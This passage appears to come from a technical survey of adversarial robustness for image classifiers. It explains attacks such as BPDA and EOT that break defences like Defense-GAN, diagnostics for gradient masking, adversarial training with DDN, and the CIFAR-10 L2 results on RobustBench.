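These accuracies measure robustness to perturbations computed for the network without the input transformation. Guo and colleagues criticised other defences for violating the principle that an attacker may know the defence's design, but none of their own attacks took the transformation into account.

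### Projecting digits onto a generator's outputs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell such images from real ones. A generator trained on clean digits should produce digits but not digits with adversarial perturbations. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used this to clean an image x before classifying it:

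1. Draw 10 random vectors z.
2. From each one, take 200 gradient steps that reduce ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the vector z* whose image is closest to x.
4. Classify G(z*) instead of x.

Later defences use diffusion models for a similar purpose.

On MNIST, four classifiers protected this way kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under a white-box Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which left the unprotected ones with 3.2% to 14.1%. The attack had no distance budget and ran for 100 iterations. To differentiate through the defence, it had to work backwards through every step of the search

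z_{k+1} = z_k − η ∇_z ‖G(z_k) − x‖²

where η is the step length. Samangouei and colleagues expected this to become prohibitive as the number of steps grew, and counted it as a strength of the defence.

The search for z* is far from exact. With 100 steps and a single random start, one classifier's clean accuracy on MNIST was 70%, while 20 starts raised it to 99.7%. A longer search can lower accuracy because the reconstruction begins to include the perturbation. Increasing the number of steps from 400 to 1,600 lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 90.8% under a one-step L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3, transferred from another network.

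### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradient and an attack for each. Shattered gradients come from steps with no useful derivative or from numerical instability, stochastic gradients from random draws, and vanishing or exploding gradients from long chains of computation.

A defence that rounds its input shatters gradients. Suppose it computes f(g(x)), where g rounds each entry of x and f is the network. A small change to x usually leaves g(x) unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is undefined where an entry jumps to a new level.

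BPDA exploits the fact that such a transformation changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real g forwards but treats it as the identity function on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In practice, this means transforming the image, computing the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applying the step to the original one.

Take the linear classifier used earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, at the point (0.6, 0.8), and round each entry to the nearest quarter. The true gradient is zero, so PGD cannot move. BPDA gives the gradient (3, 4), and the attacker lowers the score by stepping 0.1 at a time in the opposite direction:

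| Distance moved | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.75) | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | (0.54, 0.72) | (0.50, 0.75) | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | (0.48, 0.64) | (0.50, 0.75) | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | (0.42, 0.56) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 |

The first two steps don't change the rounded values, but the attack keeps following the approximate gradient until they do. Along this line, the label flips at a distance of 0.53, compared with 0.6 without rounding. Rounding therefore stopped PGD without making the classifier more robust.

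If the output of the transformation g is not close to its input, the attacker can replace g on the backward pass with any smooth function h that resembles it. The gradients are then slightly wrong at each step, but useful enough on average over many steps. The forward pass must still use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used h in both directions, the attack was either useless or many times weaker.

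### Stochastic gradients and EOT

A crop of 90 by 90 pixels covers 16% of a 224 by 224 image. The gradient from one random crop is therefore zero for the other 84% of the pixels, and the next crop gives a different gradient. An attacker who follows the gradient from one crop at a time may find a perturbation that works for that crop but fails on the others.

EOT attacks the average instead. If the defence applies a transformation t drawn at random from a distribution T, the attacker optimises the expected output, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

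∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The sum runs over k fresh draws at each step. If t is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA inside the sum.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an example that is adversarial under a moderate number of random draws will often remain adversarial under new ones, even when the number of possible draws is exponentially large. They advise evaluators to fix the random draw first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.

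### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

Backpropagation through a loop multiplies one factor for each step. Over 200 steps, a constant factor of 0.9 would shrink the first step's contribution to less than a billionth of its size, while a constant factor of 1.1 would multiply it by about 190 million. Real factors are matrices and vary from step to step, but a long loop can still easily make gradients vanishingly small or extremely large.

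Reparameterisation removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defence leaves its outputs unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

When g leaves h(z) unchanged, the defended classifier's output f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z without differentiating g. For Defense-GAN, the generator is the obvious choice of h, since a perfect projection would not change any image the generator can produce.

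### The transformations fall to zero

Athalye and colleagues attacked the input transformations using EOT for cropping and rescaling and BPDA with the identity function for the other four. They tested the attacks on an Inception-v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet images, using a random target class for each. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defences at a relative distortion of 0.01. The new attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%.

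The published paper's text gives a root-mean-square distortion of 0.05, which is almost certainly a slip for the 0.005 listed as the L2 distortion in the results table. The text equates 0.05 with a relative distortion of 0.01, but both figures can't be right. Relative distortion is the root-mean-square distortion divided by the root-mean-square value of the image. That value is at most 1 because no entry exceeds 1, so the relative distortion can't be smaller than the root-mean-square distortion. A root-mean-square distortion of 0.005 does give a relative distortion of 0.01 for an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, which is typical of an ordinary photograph.

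A root-mean-square distortion of 0.005 is an L2 norm of 2.6 at the 299 by 299 pixels that Inception-v3 normally receives, which is within the usual budget of 3.0. Taken literally, the slip would give a norm of 26 and make the attack look far weaker than it was. An earlier version of the paper has a similar mismatch, with a root-mean-square distortion of 0.007 beside a relative distortion of 0.0003. That version also reports 0.5% accuracy instead of 0%.

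*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also reports that adaptive attacks defeated cropping and rescaling, along with two other randomised preprocessing methods. Randomness had been central to the case for these defences, but later work gives it little support. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that defences rarely gain from randomness unless there is a principled reason to include it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding it wherever possible, partly because an attacker can try again. If a defence classifies an adversarial image correctly in 90% of independent draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error.

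### Defense-GAN falls more slowly

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first assumed that the projection was perfect. They searched over the generator's inputs and minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. This succeeded for every image, with a mean L2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. So adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, and restricting the classifier to those outputs cannot remove them.

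The same images did not fool the actual defence. Its search should have returned each image unchanged, but with 10 or 20 random starts and a finite number of steps, it often found a different generator output, which the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real projection using BPDA, with the identity function on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 55%.

The distortion reported for Defense-GAN also needs converting, by a different factor. The results table again lists 0.005, but for MNIST the paper divides the L2 norm by 784, the number of pixels, rather than by the square root of 784. This is clear from the undefended classifier, whose mean perturbation is reported as both 0.0019 and 1.45. The largest successful perturbation, 0.0051 in these units, therefore has an L2 norm of 4.0, much larger than the budget of 1.5 that is more common on MNIST.

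A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reported an attack that cut the remaining 55% to 3% on the full MNIST test set, with no perturbation above 4.0. This attack also searched over the generator's inputs, but allowed for the inexact projection. At each step it added 100 random noise vectors of fixed length to the generated image and averaged the loss over them, so that it would still work if the defence landed on a neighbouring image. In effect, the attack combined reparameterisation with EOT.

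The defence's settings affect how precise its projection is. Athalye and colleagues had tested it with 20,000 gradient steps and 20 starts, far more than the 200 steps and 10 starts in the original paper. The shorter search varies more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six noise levels for each image and reduced accuracy to 5% under the original settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites their work as having broken Defense-GAN. All of these accuracies are for a budget of 4.0. At 1.5 the defence may well keep some of its advantage, since the mean perturbation was 2.1 even with a perfect projection.

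Across the whole 2018 study, seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and adversarial training was the main survivor.

### Five warning signs

The study also lists the signs of gradient masking mentioned earlier. Each one is a result that should be impossible if the attack is working properly:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can search more thoroughly within the same budget, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
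2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge, mainly the gradients, must be leading the attack astray.
3. Attacks without a budget fall short of 100% success. With no limit on distance, the attacker could turn the image into one from another class.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Sampling is a very inefficient search in thousands of dimensions, so it should not beat a method that knows which way the loss rises. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points per image.
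5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one and normally many more.

The original Defense-GAN results show the third sign, since a Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on perturbation size left at least 91.6% accuracy on MNIST. A classifier that Jalal and colleagues trained with the help of their own attack comes close to showing the fifth, because its accuracy barely fell as the budget grew. Under 40 steps of L2 PGD on MNIST, it was 96.3% accurate at a budget of 1.5 and 95.2% accurate at 2.5, while the accuracy of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training fell from 89.9% to 76.1%. The classifier may really be that robust, but the comparison used only PGD, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that L2 PGD can fail badly on MNIST. A gradient-free attack would be the natural way to check.

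Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not catch every case of gradient masking, but many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) used Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during adversarial training how much to add. The paper that introduced it had reported none of the five signs.

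Popovic and colleagues tested weight noise only under L-infinity attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training alone had 50.9% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD. Adding noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. They found the same reversal in every version they tried, including a transformer on all 1,000 classes. One possible reason is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in training. The noisy network's clean accuracy was four points higher, as one would expect after training against a weaker attack.

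The five signs did not reveal this because they are based on comparing the results of standard attacks with each other. If random noise moderately weakens all the gradient attacks, iterative attacks can still beat one-step attacks, and larger budgets can still help. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they don't claim this would make it complete.

### Testing the attack itself

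Later diagnostics look directly at how an attack runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six measurements, most of them with a standard repair:

| Problem | How the indicator detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
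| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss is still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last 10 steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The example fools the substitute the attacker differentiated, but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
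| Failure without a budget | An attack with no distance limit still fails | Change the loss |

The third problem was a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The fifth problem applies to Guo and colleagues' tests of their transformations, because their attacks used the undefended network as a substitute for the defended one.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence based on that work, which uses random image transformations, on 100 CIFAR-10 images under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The original attack left 32% accuracy, and the indicators showed that its loss was unstable, that it had discarded successful adversarial examples, and that its search was unfinished. Fixing these problems reduced accuracy to 0%. Two strong automated gradient attacks without those fixes had reduced it only to 12%.

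The last indicator also flagged six published defences that had seemed sound. Their measured accuracies ranged from 47% to 90% under the same L-infinity budget, but attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to ten of the ten images tried for each defence. This shows that the optimiser can get stuck on these networks. The accuracies within the budget may still be correct, since the attack may search well near the image and stall further away. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can be weak even if it triggers none of the six indicators, because they cover only known failures.

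Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, slightly modify a defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack on it. If the attack misses these examples, its failure to find any in the original network is weak evidence that none exist. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many robustness tests still use unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

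## Adversarial training inside an L2 ball

Adversarial training, the main defence that held up in the 2018 study, trains the network on attacked images instead of clean ones. It changes nothing else, so at test time the classifier is an ordinary network that an attacker can differentiate directly.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss the attacker could cause there:

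minimise over θ: the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of L2 PGD, using the current weights.
3. Hold each perturbation δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights.
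4. Update the weights to reduce that loss.

The third step treats δ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the true worst case, because the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point that attains it. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so in practice the justification is also approximate.

The inner attack accounts for most of the compute in adversarial training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that a widely used set of L2-robust ImageNet networks was trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) with three PGD steps of length 2ε/3. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass, so this training takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training. The three steps can cover a total distance of 2ε, just enough to cross the ball.

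For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. If s is the score in favour of the correct class, the worst perturbation lowers it by ε‖w‖, and adversarial training minimises

log(1 + exp(−(s − ε‖w‖)))

In the earlier example, w = (3, 4) and s = 3, so the boundary is 0.6 away. At a budget of 0.5, the worst-case score is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, compared with 0.05 on the clean input. Doubling every weight and the bias doubles the worst-case score to 1 and reduces the loss to 0.31. But at a budget of 1, the worst-case score is −2, and the same doubling makes it −4 and raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. When the boundary lies within the budget, larger logits increase the loss, and training has to move the boundary.

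Defensive distillation inflated the logits by a factor of about 100. Adversarial training penalizes such inflation at every input where the network is not yet robust, which may be why Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that robust networks are markedly underconfident.

### When the inner attack is too weak

Suppose the inner attack takes a single step of length ε along the gradient at x. Training then lowers the loss at one point per image. The network can do this by keeping the loss low throughout the ball, or by changing its gradient at x so that the step misses the points where the loss is high. Either change lowers the training loss, and the second is often easier. Rony and colleagues describe the outcome as a degenerate solution, in which the network's own gradients produce easy examples and training on them achieves little.

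The collapse can be sudden. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step L-infinity attack kept 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255. At 8/255 they kept 0.0%, though their clean accuracy was still 84.9%. Three modified one-step methods avoided the collapse and reached between 36% and 42% at 8/255. The best of these kept 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, so even its robustness was overestimated by PGD. These are all L-infinity results, but the argument about a single step applies equally to L2.

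A multi-step attack is harder to misdirect because it recomputes the gradient at each new point, so distorting the gradient at x misdirects only the first step. Training against a multi-step attack can still leave gradients masked under a different norm. For example, L2 PGD badly overestimated the robustness of the MNIST network, which had been trained against a multi-step L-infinity attack.

### The DDN attack

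A minimum-norm attack can also supply training examples if it is fast enough. The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow mainly because it searches for the weight c, whose best value varies between images. Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no such weight. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length. DDN starts with δ = 0 and a radius of 1, then repeats these steps:

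1. Compute the loss gradient at the current point and rescale it to length α.
2. Add it to δ.
3. If the current point already fools the network, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale δ so that its length equals the new radius, which places the image on a sphere around x.
5. Clip the entries to the range 0 to 1 and round them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

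The attack returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the network. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, and γ is 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 consecutive reductions would take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find a one-level change in a single input entry.

On the linear classifier above, the gradient always points the same way, so only the radius matters. The clean image is not adversarial, so the first radius is 1.05. That point fools the classifier, and the radius then shrinks by 5% at a time to 0.629 at step 11 and 0.597 at step 12, just short of the boundary at 0.6. The radius then alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. The successful radii therefore decrease slowly, from 0.627 to 0.626, 0.624 and so on. By step 47 the attack has found an adversarial example at 0.601.

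DDN adjusts the perturbation's norm based only on whether the label has changed, so unbounded growth in the cross-entropy loss cannot upset the balance between loss and distance. Like L2 PGD, it rescales the gradient to compensate for wide variation in the gradient's length.

### Training on DDN examples

With 100 steps, DDN attacked a thousand CIFAR-10 images in 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.150. The full Carlini-Wagner attack took about 1,790 seconds for a mean of 0.154. When Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 steps, it ran about as fast as DDN, but its perturbations were at least 15% larger than DDN's.

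This difference determines whether training on minimum-norm examples is feasible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at these speeds, 30 epochs of attacks would take about two hours with DDN and a month with Carlini-Wagner. These timings are for a small network, and both attacks would take longer on the larger one that Rony and colleagues trained.

Rony and colleagues train on a different example from the one PGD training uses. PGD searches for the point with the highest loss in the ball, whereas DDN searches for the nearest adversarial example. If that example lies outside the ball, they project it back in. If it lies well inside, the network trains on a point just past its decision boundary, which pushes the boundary outwards. They acknowledge that this method lacks the theoretical backing of the min-max objective, but point out that PGD only approximates that objective.

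"Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses" (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images for 200 epochs, then on examples from the paper's DDN attack for 30 more, with an L2 budget of 1.0. An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all three attacks used in the evaluation, which were Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and a 1,000-step DDN attack. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the network's robust accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for a network from Mądry and colleagues and 0.1% for an undefended one. Clean accuracy was 89.0% for the DDN-trained network and 87.3% for Mądry's.

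The 11.5-point lead is probably weaker evidence for DDN than it seems. Rony and colleagues downloaded Mądry's network, which appears to be the one trained against L-infinity perturbations. RobustBench's public L-infinity leaderboard lists a network from the same paper with the same architecture and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. If the downloaded network was trained in L-infinity, the two networks being compared differ in both the attack and the norm used in training. Later L2 records came from fixed-budget training, not DDN examples.

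### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

Results from 2018 are hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks. AutoAttack made the choice uniform. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step length that adjusts automatically.
- The same attack on a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling the logits does not affect.
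- A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack, which queries the network and uses no gradients.

The last one guards against gradient masking. Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around this suite and admit only classifiers on which they expect the suite to be reliable. They set three conditions for admission, each of which excludes a type of defence described in the previous section.

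| Condition | Would exclude | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are generally not zero | Bit-depth reduction | Gradient attacks fail, gradient-free ones are weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute chosen for each defence |
| No randomness in the forward pass | Random cropping, image quilting | Random draws make gradient estimates noisy, EOT is not always enough, and the label can change between runs |
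| No optimisation loop at test time | Defense-GAN | Differentiating through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attackers need losses designed by hand |

RobustBench's entry rules are practical and do not imply that every excluded defence is weak. Croce and colleagues note that randomness can improve robustness and supports some certificates. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and offer to relax them once a reliable standard test exists. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) observe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive models that remain all rely on adversarial training. The dominance of these models on RobustBench is therefore not evidence that they outperform the excluded defences.

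AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even within RobustBench's rules, so the benchmark also accepts results from adaptive attacks and gives each model a "best known" robust accuracy. This figure is usually very close to the AutoAttack score, but one CIFAR-10 defence built on differential equations scored 71.3% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and fell to 64.2% when evaluators added perturbations generated on the network it was built from. AutoAttack alone reduced four other published defences on the same list to below 2%.

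### The L2 record on CIFAR-10

The record for robust accuracy under L2 attack rose by more than 12 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. The figures below come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), except for the final row, which comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 or 128/255 (0.502). The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy to give the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack.

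| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 88.5% | 73.7% | 83% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 90.9% | 74.5% | 82% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 92.4% | 80.4% | 87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real images from outside | 95.7% | 82.3% | 86% |
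| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 95.54% | 84.86% | 89% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 97.00% | 86.06% | 89% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers give their depth and width. ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer that divides the image into 2-by-2-pixel patches. Enlarging the network alone added less than a point in 2020, while the introduction of generated images coincided with a gain of about six points.

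The newest network, the transformer, leads the 2023 network by 1.2 points only because its clean accuracy is higher. The last column shows that an attacker can spoil about 11% of the images each network classifies correctly. The transformer does reach this level with fewer weights. A smaller version with 85 million weights, compared with 267 million for the WideResNet, had 85.9% robust accuracy after longer training.

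Both groups trained with TRADES, a variant of the min-max objective. TRADES adds the loss on the clean image to β times the largest change in the network's predictions that a perturbation within the ball can cause. Raising β usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

### What the generated images contribute

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. Past a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Wang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Without extra images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.4% at the best epoch and 45.3% at the end of training, when the gap between training and test images was nearly 60 points.

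Adding 100,000 generated images reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last epochs from 9.1 points to 5.4, and adding 500,000 eliminated it. Final robust accuracy rose to 62.8% with 500,000 images and 64.5% with 50 million, so a network of this size trained for 400 epochs got most of the benefit from the first 500,000. Making good use of more images required a larger network and longer training.

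The generated images help even though the diffusion model that produced them was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. The model adds no outside information about what a frog looks like, but it supplies frog images that the classifier cannot memorise. For their record L2 network, Wang and colleagues drew 20% of each batch from the original photographs and 80% from the generated images. Over 2,000 epochs, the network trained on each photograph about 400 times and on each generated image 1.6 times on average.

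Quality matters as well as quantity. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps the diffusion model took to produce an image and measured the outcome with FID, a score of how far the generated images differ as a group from real ones (lower is better). The robust accuracies are again for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with a million generated images:

| Steps | FID | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
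|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 62.8% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 63.4% |

Poor images hurt results considerably, but slightly improving good images gained only half a point. Conditioning the diffusion model on class labels also helped. Using an unconditional model gave only 62.5% at 20 steps, partly because its images were slightly worse and perhaps partly because their labels had to be predicted by another classifier.

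The L2 results roughly separate the effect of the better generator from that of more images and longer training. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 80.4% robust accuracy with one million images from an older diffusion model, and 81.2% with one million from the newer model, despite training for half as many epochs. Increasing the set to 50 million images and training for five times as many epochs raised accuracy to 84.9%. The better generator therefore contributed at least about 0.7 points, and the larger set and longer training together contributed 3.7. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effects of set size and training length under L2.

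Wu and colleagues found that the transformers were almost as robust when trained only on generated images as when trained on the best mixture of generated images and original photographs. Under 40 steps of L-infinity PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 73.6% with only generated images, 73.8% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated, and 56.9% with only the original photographs.

More recent work also uses the diffusion model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image toward the diffusion model's representation of it. They report consistent gains beyond those from training on generated images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But they trained at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so the effect on L2 robustness is an open question.

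### The best results in late 2026

The transformer's 86.06% appears to be the highest L2 result on CIFAR-10 from adversarial training alone. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of the models on RobustBench, lists MeanSparse at the top of the L2 track with 87.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is an extra layer added to a network after training. An adaptive attack lowered its L-infinity score from 75.28% to 73.10%, so its L2 score may also be too high.

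The L-infinity records are considerably lower. Wu and colleagues' best transformer for that norm had 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It had the same architecture as the L2 network but was trained separately.

ImageNet has no comparable L2 ranking, because RobustBench evaluates it only at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The top entry there, also a MeanSparse model, has 62.12% robust accuracy, but that figure is a poor guide to robustness at an L2 budget of 3.0. L2-trained ImageNet networks have existed for years, and training very large transformers on web-scale image collections has since raised L2 robustness well above earlier records. Still, no single result is as well established as the CIFAR-10 record, because ImageNet lacks a shared L2 budget and a maintained ranking.

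### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network only with earlier robust networks, so they don't show how much accuracy the defence loses. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with networks trained in the ordinary way. The 20 models on the CIFAR-10 L2 track had a mean clean accuracy of 91.8%, 7.7 points below the best ordinary network's 99.5%. The gap for L-infinity models on CIFAR-10 was 12.0 points. Bunzel attributes the smaller gap for L2 models to the weaker L2 budget.

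Part of the gap comes from the choice of architecture. The mean gap on the L2 track was only 3.5 points when models were compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 4.0 points for the nine models with an exact match.

A figure caption in *VanillaBench* conflicts with the paper's tables. According to the caption, the L2 track is the only one where some robust models match or exceed the ordinary reference of 99.44% in clean accuracy. In the tables, the most accurate L2 model trails the best ordinary network by 3.76 points, which puts it at 95.74%, or 3.7 points below the caption's reference.

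The caption may reflect a different comparison, in which the same model, a WideResNet-70-16, was 0.40 points more accurate than a much smaller WideResNet-40-8 trained without adversarial examples. Bunzel used the smaller network for lack of a published accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16 trained that way. When the architectures matched exactly, every L2 model was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by at least 0.84 points.

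The L2 transformer from 2025, which is not among Bunzel's models, narrows the clean-accuracy gap to the best ordinary network to 2.5 points, but it still makes six times as many errors on clean images (3.0% against 0.5%). Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2020, so a gain in one does not require a fixed loss in the other. The trade-off is easier to see within a single training recipe. When Wang and colleagues raised β from 2 to 5 under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1% and robust accuracy rose from 62.3% to 63.4%.

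### Larger budgets and other norms

Perturbations smaller than ε can still fool a network trained in an L2 ball of radius ε, and its accuracy does not drop abruptly beyond ε. Rony and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 1.0. Its accuracy fell from 89.0% on clean images to 67.6% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0. The median adversarial perturbation had a norm of 0.82, so most images were vulnerable within the training radius.

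Transfer from L-infinity training to L2 attacks is substantial. The network from Mądry and colleagues, assuming it is the L-infinity one, kept 56.1% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 24.4% at 1.0, when the undefended network had almost nothing left at either. The MNIST results follow the same pattern:

| MNIST network | Accuracy at L2 budget 1.5 | Accuracy at L2 budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40.8% | 9.2% |
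| Mądry's, apparently trained under L-infinity | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| DDN-trained under L2 | 87.2% | 74.8% |

The middle row probably overstates robustness, since gradient attacks overestimate the robustness of Mądry's MNIST network. Under DeepFool alone, the network still had 93.1% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5.

A linear classifier shows what governs the transfer. An L-infinity attacker with budget ε changes every entry by ε and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w, the sum of its absolute values. An L2 attacker needs a perturbation of length

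ε ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖

to do the same damage. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this length is 0.03 if a single entry carries all the weight, and 1.74 if all the entries carry equal weight. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, it is 1.39, nearly three times the usual L2 budget.

L-infinity training penalises a large ‖w‖₁, so it favours gradients concentrated in fewer entries. Mądry's network seems to show this. Its accuracy is 44.0% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Interpolating between Rony and colleagues' results suggests that an L2 attack would need a length of about 0.7 to reduce accuracy to the same level, well below 1.39. The estimate is rough because the two sets of attacks differ and a deep network is not linear.

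L2 training penalises ‖w‖ but does not specifically penalise ‖w‖₁. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 probably affects an L2-trained network as much as an L2 attack of more than 1.0 would, and at 1.0 the DDN-trained network's accuracy had already fallen to 39.9%. At the usual budgets, L2 training should therefore protect against L-infinity attacks much less well than L-infinity training protects against L2 attacks. The record accuracy of 86% at an L2 budget of 0.5 does not imply accuracy near 86% against an L-infinity attack at 8/255.

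Architecture can also affect transfer. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained transformers under L-infinity and replaced their first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to L-infinity attacks, and improved generalisation to other threat models even more.

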